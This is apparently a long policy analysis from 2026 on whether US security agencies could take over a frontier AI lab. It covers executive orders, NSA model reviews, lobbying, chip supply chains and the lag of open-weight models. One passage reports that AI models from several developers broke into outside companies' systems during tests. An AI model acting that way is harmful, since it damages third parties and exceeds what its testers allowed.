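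Anthropic was offering the government a narrow gatekeeping power, with a much stricter standard than officials had to meet in June, when they restricted its models without first going to court. That experience gave the company an obvious reason to want a judge involved, although it could also sincerely believe that courts make better decisions than a few people around the president.

Safety advocates complained that Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company had enough access to give legislators a full confidential draft, but it had to retreat on part of the text once the public could read it. The draft is evidence of what Anthropic wants, but it would be good evidence of the company's influence only if it became law.

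Even if Congress passed the bill, a rule about blocking releases might not stop officials from telling a lab what to build. The Pentagon could still offer a contract, or the president could invoke the Defense Production Act and argue in court over its scope. To rule out a takeover, Congress would have to limit those powers too.

### A divided industry

The argument from industry influence is strongest if the companies act together, but in 2026 they spent heavily against one another. Fortune (2026) described the Bores race as the first in which both sides of the industry fought over the same seat, and found that AI companies had gained very little from their spending across 35 elections. In November they backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th District.

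This division matters because an agency could take over one leading lab without defeating the whole industry. The lab's rivals might stay quiet, especially if they expected to gain its customers and researchers.

Although the companies were fighting over regulation, they could still agree to oppose a government takeover. A donor to Leading the Future who wants fewer rules is unlikely to want the military deciding what OpenAI trains. Many of Public First's donors want more public oversight, which is very different from NSA control. If the government took over one lab, investors in the others would start to fear that theirs was next. The two networks could quickly unite, unless the government bought one of them off with contracts first.

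Sceptics sometimes overstate the AI industry's electoral power, and the industry's critics can understate it. La Shawn Ford, an Illinois legislator who had supported state rules for AI and cryptocurrency, won his primary and then his House seat despite heavy spending against him. But the $2.5 million that White counts as spent against Ford came from the cryptocurrency industry, and the AI industry's biggest target, Bores, lost.

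### What voters dislike

Public distrust is a more serious problem for the industry. Koltai cites polls showing that distrust of AI crosses party lines. On the day of the midterms, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A March Pew survey cited by Fortune found that about a third of Americans thought data centres did more harm than good for the environment, energy costs and the quality of life nearby. The ballot measures are stronger evidence of how people vote, but they probably exaggerate national opposition because they came from places where someone had organized a vote on the subject.

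An unpopular industry is poorly placed to resist the government. When Andrews attacked Graham over data centres, she presented the industry's support for Graham as a reason to vote for someone else. A president who took control of an AI company could likewise portray anyone who objected as a friend of the billionaires.

None of this means that the public wants security agencies to run AI, since a person could easily distrust both OpenAI and the NSA. The Pew survey and the ballot measures were about data centres, and people who want the Pentagon in charge of AI could have answered the same way as people who want nobody to build it at all.

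Voters who dislike data centres could also obstruct a government project. The project Aschenbrenner describes needs a giant computing cluster, and people would have to live near it and share its power grid. The federal government could avoid a local vote by building on federal land, but it would have a harder time hiding the effect on electricity bills.

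## Federal AI policy since January 2025

Voters may distrust the AI companies, but the White House has mostly sided with them. Since January 2025 President Trump has repealed his predecessor's AI order, tried to stop states from writing their own rules and promised not to hold the industry back. Sceptics infer that an administration this reluctant to regulate AI companies will not take them over. That would follow if a takeover were just very strict regulation, but a government can drop rules that protect the public while increasing its own control over the same companies. The federal government did a little of both in 2026.

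### Repeals, plans and the fight over state laws

President Biden's AI order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to test them and report to the government. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to compel the reports. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law firm Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, took the repeal as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation. According to TechTarget, a second order from Trump that month aimed to remove other rules that officials saw as barriers to AI development.

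Trump's repeal ended a reporting rule that relied on the Defense Production Act. It did not change the act itself or remove any of the powers that a president might use to direct a lab.

In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 federal actions on infrastructure, innovation and international policy. CIO Dive reported that Trump promised at the launch to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". In 2025 he preferred to pursue that goal through deregulation. But if officials came to think that the private labs were losing the race, or leaking their best models to China, the same goal would become a reason for the government to step in.

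The Trump administration has had less success against state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on such laws from Trump's budget bill. In December Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. A National Policy Framework with recommendations for Congress followed in March 2026. Its recommendation on the security risks of advanced models was vague: Congress should "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry.

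The most ambitious attempt in Congress came on June 4, 2026, when Representative Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the override covers laws "targeting the development of AI models", and that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

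Even the bill that would override the most state rules would bring auditors into four frontier labs. Overriding state law shifts decisions to the federal government but doesn't determine how strict federal rules will be. It also has little bearing on the Pentagon, which state legislatures could not control anyway.

### An order cancelled and revived

The White House's attitude toward AI changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos proved able to find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. Some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring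 to the agency that must approve new drugs before they can be sold.

The White House then invited technology executives to the Oval Office on May 21 to watch Trump sign an executive order, but he called off the signing hours beforehand. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former AI czar David Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On June 2 he signed a very similar text without a ceremony, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*.

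The main difference was the length of the review. Under the May draft, developers could have given the government a model up to 90 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The June order cut this to 30 days. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Sacks led the opposition to the original wording and called the shorter period a "game changer", because labs could take part without delaying their releases. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), described it as the AI industry's latest victory over heavier federal oversight.

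The lobbying shortened the review, but this was a smaller victory than it seemed. Participation was voluntary in both versions, and Lennett notes that both ruled out mandatory licensing. The NSA still ended up with a central role.

The episode partly supports the sceptics' argument. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks got the president to cancel a signing over a voluntary review, and they would presumably fight much harder against an order to merge the labs. But the delay lasted only 12 days. Despite the objections, officials were still convinced, presumably by Mythos, that they needed to see these models early.

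### The label a company cannot refuse

The White House published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In the first section, Trump refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Section 3 sets up the review, only part of which is voluntary for companies.

| Step | Who decides | Can a developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a classified threshold for hacking ability | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | No, and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate" |
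| Labelling a model a "covered frontier model" | The NSA director, after consulting other offices | No |
| Giving the government early access | The developer | Yes |
| Choosing which trusted partners get the model next | The developer and the government together | Yes |

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, told developers in a post quoted by Breaking Defense, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right about the order's text, but the order gives the label no legal effect on the developer. Nobody has to stop selling a model because the NSA director has classed it as covered. The NSA does get an official list of the models that the government considers dangerous. Attaching duties to that list later, by a new order or law, would be far easier than drawing up a list from nothing during a crisis.

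Section 3(c) of the order is the sceptics' strongest textual evidence. It states that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This does limit what officials can do under the order, but it applies only to powers they might claim under section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law. It also states that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that thought officials were running a disguised licensing scheme would have to sue on some other ground. Section 3(c) did not prevent the government from using export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models ten days after the order.

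Several gaps in the order suggest that it doesn't give the NSA much control over development. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme misses models if a major developer stays out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, contains staff reactions that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published on the day of the signing. In it, O'Brien points out that companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before release, and never release some of them. He wants the NSA to test these internal models too.

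The review's omission of internal models matters more for a takeover than for public safety. A lab uses its internal models to help build the next ones, so an agency that sees only models about to be released learns late what the lab is doing and has little chance to change it. If a later order extended the review to internal models, officials would see development as it happened. They would still not be directing it, but they would know enough to start giving sensible orders, which they may not know enough to do now.

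The word "voluntary" also needs qualifying. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June the White House publicly pressed Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI and Google were already doing. A company that wants export licences, power connections and federal contracts may decide that refusing isn't worth it. Washington has this kind of influence over most large companies, and here it let the government examine some models.

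### Memorandum 11 and the government as customer

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum to the security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to make the most advanced frontier models available to their staff "without delay" and to buy from several suppliers so that they don't depend on one.

Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off, degrade or substantially change an AI system the agencies rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows. An agency's head can grant exceptions of up to a year. The background to these rules was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use.

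These terms are strict, but they are the kind a customer sets. A company that rejects them loses government business but can still train and sell its next model, so by the Boeing test it has not been taken over. Agencies would start directing the company if they relied on the phrase "or other means" to control its main research outside the contract. The memorandum does not clearly authorize that.

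Other clauses could matter more in the long run, because they would reduce the agencies' dependence on the labs or bring officials closer to them:

- Where a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons, agencies may "develop AI technologies internally".
- Officials had 90 days to plan for secure, advanced computing centres, if Congress provides the money.
- The federal personnel office had 120 days to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government, who could help when needed.
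- Security agencies had the same 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. They might help vet a company's staff, protect its data centres, attack its models in joint exercises or do security research that it could not do alone.

The last of these is close to the protection from Chinese spies that Aschenbrenner thought only a government project could provide. If the agencies can supply it to a lab that remains private, his main reason for a takeover is much weaker. But guards and vetting officers also give a government a lasting presence in a company, and one of the commenters on Tabarrok's post expected officials to gain influence this way. An official who helps decide which researchers are trustworthy has some say over who works on the next model. For now, a company can turn the arrangement down, since it applies only to "willing" companies.

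Two former officials assess the memorandum in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the United States is a large customer for a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". In his view, the government cannot outbuild the frontier labs, so it uses contracts and security help to get leverage over them. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the memorandum changes less than the White House suggests and continues much of the Biden policy it replaced.

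Nguyen's account is the best evidence in this group of documents that the agencies don't expect to run a lab. Agencies that thought they could build frontier models themselves would have little need for so many rules about buying them. The account is less reassuring about whether they will try to direct a lab, since a customer that can't do without its supplier has a strong motive to control it. The agencies saw the risk of this dependence in the summer of 2026, when parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5 because of the government's own export-control dispute with Anthropic, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

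It is hard to know how far the agencies have got. The 90-day deadlines fell on September 3 and the 120-day deadlines on October 3. A classified annex covering the most sensitive questions was also due on September 3.

### The unpublished framework

Officials completed the voluntary testing framework on schedule, by August 1, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On August 4 White House staff went over it with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details, which left American allies and many developers unsure what the framework contained. On September 10 CBS News found that the White House had still not published it.

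Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people the White House briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities that poses national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models. During the 30-day review, only some employees could use the model, which would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. Several offices would take part, with no single agency in charge. Officials encouraged companies to send models as close to public release as possible.

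That last request, for a nearly finished model, is hard to reconcile with a plan to direct development. Officials who wanted to shape a model would ask for it early, while the developer could still change it easily. A nearly finished model is more useful for finding out what the public, or an enemy, will soon be able to do. But the storage and logging rules would accustom companies to handling their models a little like state secrets.

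Secrecy has given the government a different kind of power. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' fears that Washington may be quietly choosing who gets a head start in the AI race. The Next Web argues that classified tests, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview are in practice a gate on releases, because companies cannot publicly challenge them. That is somewhat overstated, since a company can skip the review and release its model anyway. The review becomes a gate only if companies expect to suffer for skipping it, as some probably do after what happened to Anthropic in June.

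Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. The statement was unusually blunt, but it could mean that the NSA would use models through the companies' own services, run copies on government computers or test them against classified networks. Kosiba did not name the companies or say whether any had shown the agency an unreleased model, and Defense One could not confirm that the early-access scheme was fully working.

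All the uses Defense One lists are forms of access, the mildest of the four degrees of control. Kosiba's remark shows that the NSA is interested, but it is weak evidence for favouring either the sceptics' forecast or Aschenbrenner's, because an agency that planned to go further would also start by asking for access.

### How the White House answered the hacking incidents

Aschenbrenner expects a shock to force the federal government to act. A mild shock came in the summer of 2026, when AI models from several leading developers broke into outside companies' systems during tests. The break-ins would have given the administration a plausible justification for taking control if it had wanted one.

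Trump instead invited the companies' leaders to the White House on September 29 and had them sign a one-page pact. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the pact "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". Basu (2026) judges in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the pact makes self-regulation Washington's answer to the industry's worst run of safety failures so far, though the pact also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

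The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Trump also signed an order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of a new era. CAISI was renamed because of the order, but the new term does not change who controls the technology.

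The administration circulated a draft order for a stricter version of self-regulation, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. It would have created a self-regulatory organization between the government and the companies that make state-of-the-art models, much like the one that already exists for American stockbrokers.

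The response in September is good evidence for the sceptics, and better than the speeches of 2025, because the administration had a reason to change course and mostly did not. However, it only shows how the administration responds to a small shock. The hacking incidents embarrassed the companies and alarmed many people, but they were clearly not the start of a war. The administration settled for an informal agreement this time, but it might still send soldiers to data centres after a larger shock.

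### Whether light regulation makes a takeover less likely

Two reactions to the June order show that deregulation does not rule out a larger role for security agencies. Senator Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Lennett also reports that Thierer, who usually complains of too much government, called it a "significant win for the military-industrial complex". Both could be right, because the order requires little of companies on the public's behalf and gives a spy agency a permanent role in judging their products.

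If Congress had created a strong civilian regulator, with inspectors, legal powers and a good idea of what each lab was doing, a frightened president would have an obvious place to turn. Without one, he is more likely to turn to the security agencies, which already have classified tests, staff with security clearances and regular contact with the labs. Under Biden, testing went through NIST, a civilian body, whereas Memorandum 11 brings the testing of AI for security work inside the security agencies, as Nguyen and Horowitz explain. Weak civilian rules may therefore make the Pentagon and the NSA the overseers by default.

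This argument is plausible, but the evidence from 2026 only partly supports it. The Commerce Department imposed the June restrictions on Anthropic's models. The August framework spreads the review across several offices, and the White House has been moving AI decisions towards the president's advisers. In a crisis, oversight might default to the president and whichever advisers are present. Overseeing a lab also falls well short of telling it what to build. The NSA's new role makes it noticeably more likely that a security agency will act as a gatekeeper, and perhaps slightly more likely that one will direct what labs build.

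Trump's refusal to license AI models closes one route to a takeover for as long as the policy lasts. Licensing rules tend to grow, and a regulator that approves every model can end up designing the models.

No one knows how long the current policy will last. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and Trump ended it with a signature. Trump also planned a signing of his own, cancelled it, and then went ahead, all in under two weeks. The sceptics' forecast runs to the end of 2028, three weeks before Trump's term ends, so a new president would not normally affect it. However, Trump often changes his mind, and he could do so again before then.

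A president can issue or revoke an executive order quickly, but can't use one to spend money that Congress has not provided, and both of the June documents are subject to the "availability of appropriations". If the White House suddenly reversed its policy, it could therefore try to direct a single lab within days, but not set up the giant merged project that Aschenbrenner describes.

### What Congress might do instead

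Congress has dozens of AI bills before it, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI by September 2026, though McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that regulation might take a while. Two proposals differ greatly from the administration's approach, and neither has become law.

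Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has a draft AI bill that mentions "potential nationalization". The phrase is surprising from a member of Trump's party, but mentioning an option in a draft does not give anyone the power to use it. The mention is some evidence that the idea has become respectable enough to include in a draft bill, and that it appeals beyond Sanders and his allies.

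In September 2026 Sanders moved in another direction, introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. This would be a large intervention, but almost the opposite of a takeover. Aschenbrenner's project is meant to build superintelligence before China does. A ban that applied to the government as well as to companies would make that project illegal, and the department enforcing it would presumably be civilian.

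A Congress that gives up on deregulation won't necessarily help the security agencies. Most people who want tougher rules want to slow the labs down or protect the public from them, and putting the Pentagon in charge would not obviously do either. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democrats' midterm victory to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, but thinks it could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 lapse with the old Congress and must be reintroduced. Casar has already chosen a narrower target for the new Congress, a ban on AI that builds better AI. Trump could veto the ban, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses.

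## Chips, data centres and staff spread across countries

Sceptics argue that a security agency could seize a leading US lab but not the many things the lab depends on outside American jurisdiction. The agency would hold the weights (parameters) of the lab's models, its offices and any data centres the lab owned. It would not control the supply of new chips, because neither the president nor Congress can give orders to a factory in Taiwan. It also could not make foreign suppliers, employees, customers and investors keep cooperating, so what it had seized would start losing value at once.

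### From a design in California to a data centre

Nvidia designs its Blackwell chips in California but does not manufacture them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's chips supplied over 66 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google, Amazon and AMD, its main rivals outside China, are American too.

Nvidia sends its chip designs to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes nearly all the world's AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC etches the circuits into silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which can draw features smaller than a virus. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most expensive part of an AI chip, which comes mostly from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the processor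 and memory in a step called advanced packaging, and the finished chip goes to a data centre.

The table gives each supplier's position and a rough judgement about substitutes. The HBM figures are shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). They add up to 101 percent, presumably because of rounding.

| Step | Main suppliers | Could the US replace foreign supply by the end of 2028? |
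|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | It would not need to |
| EUV machines | ASML, the only maker | No |
| Fabrication | TSMC, about 90% of advanced production | Partly, in Arizona |
| HBM | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Very unlikely |
| Packaging | TSMC, almost all of it in Taiwan | Perhaps partly |

Losing the supply of memory chips would hurt sooner than losing ASML, the hardest supplier to replace, because a factory that already has its machines could keep working for a while without new ones. Counterpoint, a market research firm, expects most new memory factories to start production only in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). The ranking of the memory makers changes quickly. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimates from Korean export statistics that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third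 quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against $7.6 billion. Both companies are Korean, so the change does not affect Washington's position.

Putting a government lab first in Nvidia's queue would not produce many more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American chip designers used about 12 percent of the world's advanced processor production in 2025, but over 90 percent of its high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. A government could get more processors by taking factory time from phone makers, but it could get more memory and packaging only by taking them from other AI companies.

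### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate relies on customs records, which track these chips well because almost every advanced AI chip passes through Taiwan for packaging. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

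A different method gives a similar answer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers 500 large systems and puts 75 percent of their total performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that such data give only a lower bound for China, because little is public about its systems. The American share could therefore be somewhat lower, but China would need a great many hidden chips to lower it substantially.

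Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of their machines are abroad, and the figure excludes SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The US government has power over a machine if it is in the United States or if an American company owns it, and most of the world's AI compute meets at least one of these conditions.

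The largest AI clusters are in the United States, which weakens the sceptical argument considerably. Huawei's big data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, an American cluster. No public figures show how much of the compute in the United States is used to train frontier models rather than to answer customers' questions. An agency that seized Anthropic would get few data centres, because the company mostly rents its computers, but many of the owners are American companies, and the government could give them orders too.

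### What the labs have abroad

If the United States has 72 percent of recent AI compute and China has 10 percent, only 18 percent is left for all other countries. That 18 percent would have to include US developers' foreign data centres and everything that other countries' companies and governments own.

The best-known foreign project is Stargate UAE, which OpenAI announced in May 2025 with the Emirati company G42 and other partners. They planned a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, which would use over three times the power that the world's leading AI supercomputer needed in March 2025. The Pentagon could not seize the site without the UAE's consent, but the UAE could not fill it with Nvidia chips without American export licences, so each side could stop the other from using it.

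Foreign sites have other problems. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail the growth of AI compute, but could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment. A lab that moved more of its work abroad to escape Washington might provoke the takeover it feared. The Cairo Review lists "a major offshore compute loophole" among the shocks that could push the government towards tighter control.

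Google DeepMind would be the most awkward lab for the US government to take over. It was founded in London in 2010 and still has its headquarters there, though Google bought it in 2014. The US government could order its Californian parent company to hand over the weights of its Gemini models or change what it trains next, but it could not stop researchers in London from leaving for another lab in the same city. If the Pentagon seized DeepMind without British help, it would probably get a very good model but lose much of the research team.

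Britain might well help, though. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, it pooled its atomic work with the American project. Aschenbrenner proposes a similar pact for AI that would include Britain because of DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea because of the chip supply chain. The United States would therefore not have to control every part of the project itself, but its allies would have to accept a junior role in work that could decide their own security. They would probably ask for a share of the results.

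The labs do not publish staff numbers by citizenship, so it is unclear how much their American offices depend on foreigners. The number is large enough to matter, since the June order against Anthropic explicitly covered foreign nationals on its staff. Moving a lab to a secret site would cause a worse problem, because American security clearances normally require citizenship. Governments can make exceptions. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. But Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, so officials would have a reason to be stricter this time.

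An agency that directed a lab without moving it could keep many more of these people, although some would still refuse to build weapons for another country's armed forces.

Foreign customers can leave faster than employees can. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States. The share of its revenue from abroad may be much lower, because businesses pay far more than individuals. Still, if a foreign bank or ministry learned that the Pentagon was directing the lab, it would have to ask who could read its data, and it could switch to alternatives such as Chinese open-weight models.

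Investors are less mobile. The Japanese group SoftBank has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI, and the United Arab Emirates was one of the leading investors in the company's autumn funding round. If an agency took control, these investors could refuse to invest more, but they could not take back what OpenAI had already spent. Their refusal would matter most to a lab that still had to raise money every year, and little to one that Congress funded.

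### What Washington can withhold

People who expect a takeover can reply that the supply chain gives Washington more power over foreigners than they have over it. Its main tool is the foreign direct product rule, which claims US authority over goods that companies abroad make with certain American technology. Chip factories worldwide use American software and machinery, so the rule can apply to chips made in many countries. In 2020 Washington extended it to cover Huawei's chip designs, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

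Huawei has since had to build its AI chips through a separate supply chain. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The United States and several allies also restrict exports of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) calls this "weaponized interdependence", in which Washington uses its control of key infrastructure to punish those who do not comply.

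Smuggling is the most obvious limit on American leverage. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought China computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. Its middle estimate, 660,000, is about what xAI had at the time. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts.

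American policy has also been erratic. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports of AI compute to most of the world, including many friendly countries, and the Trump administration dropped the caps a few months later. It restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, but loosened controls later that year. A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case sales of the more powerful H200, and could permit exports of up to a million chips, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). By December Washington was tightening controls again. These reversals give foreign companies good reason to fear American controls and to look for suppliers that Washington cannot reach.

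China also has some leverage. More than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, which also has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking needs, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. Even a small share can matter, because a factory can stop for lack of one cheap material.

Export controls are also better at stopping sales than at forcing them. Washington can stop TSMC from serving Huawei, but it would find it harder to make TSMC build packaging lines for the NSA. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish where a company is headquartered from where production happens, and note that neither gives a government control by itself. Nvidia is headquartered in the United States, but its production is in Taiwan. TSMC is headquartered in Taiwan but has plants in Arizona,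 which the Defense Production Act would reach more easily than its Taiwanese plants.

Washington may not have to force anyone to cooperate with a takeover, though. Sceptics need to explain why TSMC or SK hynix would stop selling chips because the Pentagon had started to direct one of Nvidia's customers. Nvidia would still order and pay for the chips, and Taiwan and South Korea both rely on the United States for defence. Foreign researchers and customers seem much more likely to leave than foreign chipmakers are to stop supplying.

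### Chipmaking in Arizona

The United States is also trying to bring production home. TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has reached $265 billion, enough for six to more than ten advanced processor factories, along with packaging plants and a research centre, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026). The table combines the July status from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) with the December news from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The nanometre (nm) figures are names for manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers are newer.

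| Arizona factory | Progress |
|---|---|
| First | Increasing production of 4 nm chips in July 2026 |
| Second | Equipment due from late 2026, volume production of 3 nm chips in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | Equipment due in September 2027 |
| Fourth | Site preparation had begun by July 2026 |
| Fifth | Construction began on December 4, 2026, with no public production date |

The first Arizona factory already makes a useful generation of chips, since Nvidia's Blackwell processors use a version of TSMC's 4 nm process. Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 use 3 nm, which the Arizona site will not produce in volume until the second half of 2027. If the third factory takes as long as the second to go from installing equipment to production, it will start in the second half of 2028, just before the period covered by the sceptics' forecast ends.

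A processor made in Arizona would still need memory, which comes mostly from Korean companies, and might have to go to Taiwan for packaging. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* points out that Taiwan's chip industry includes more than 300 companies, from designers to testing firms, and TSMC cannot move all of them to Phoenix. Production in Arizona makes the United States less vulnerable to a short interruption, but an agency could not count on a complete American supply chain by the end of 2028.

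### Today's models and the next generation

The sceptical argument is weak for models that already exist. Once a lab has trained a model, an agency needs only the weights, enough computers and people who know how to run it. The United States already has plenty of computers, so the supply of new chips would hardly matter if the Pentagon mainly wanted to use the best current model against foreign networks.

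The argument is stronger for later models, because other developers would keep buying chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Suppose an agency seized a lab with a tenth of that compute and foreign suppliers then refused to sell it any more. If the growth continued, the lab's share would fall as follows:

- After one year: 10% ÷ 3.3 ≈ 3%
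- After two years: 10% ÷ 3.3² ≈ 0.9%

The old chips would stay useful for a while. Epoch AI found that the median leading chip, from Nvidia's V100 onwards, was still training frontier models 3.9 years after its release, so a seized lab could probably train at least one more generation of models. It would fall behind mainly because its rivals had more chips, and an agency could delay that by taking compute from other American companies.

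The calculation also assumes that suppliers cut off one lab and keep serving everybody else. A war or blockade around Taiwan would stop deliveries of new chips to nearly everyone within roughly two months, because packaging happens about eight weeks before shipment. Taiwan's importance to chipmaking has long seemed to give it some protection from attack, a "silicon shield", but Lawfare suggests that American export controls may be changing this by cutting China off from the island's best chips.

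In such a war the United States would start with about three-quarters of the world's AI compute and little prospect of adding to it. China would have much less, though Huawei could continue making some chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the chip supply. The shortage would give American officials a strong reason to decide who could use the existing machines and for what. Dependence on Taiwan would therefore make it hard for an agency to build the next generation of models, but it could also push the government to take control of the computers already within its reach.

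## How quickly open-weight models catch up

A published model is harder to control than chips, which are scarce and slow to make. The model is a file that anyone can copy, and no government can recover every copy. Sceptics infer that seizing a lab would hardly be worthwhile, because a model nearly as good as the lab's best will soon be free to download. The strength of this argument depends on how far open-weight models lag behind, and estimates range from about two to ten months.

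### Measuring the lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Most people measure it in the same way:

1. They choose a benchmark, or an index that combines several benchmarks into one score.
2. They find the score of the best open-weight model.
3. They look for the first closed model that scored at least as well, and count the time since it came out.

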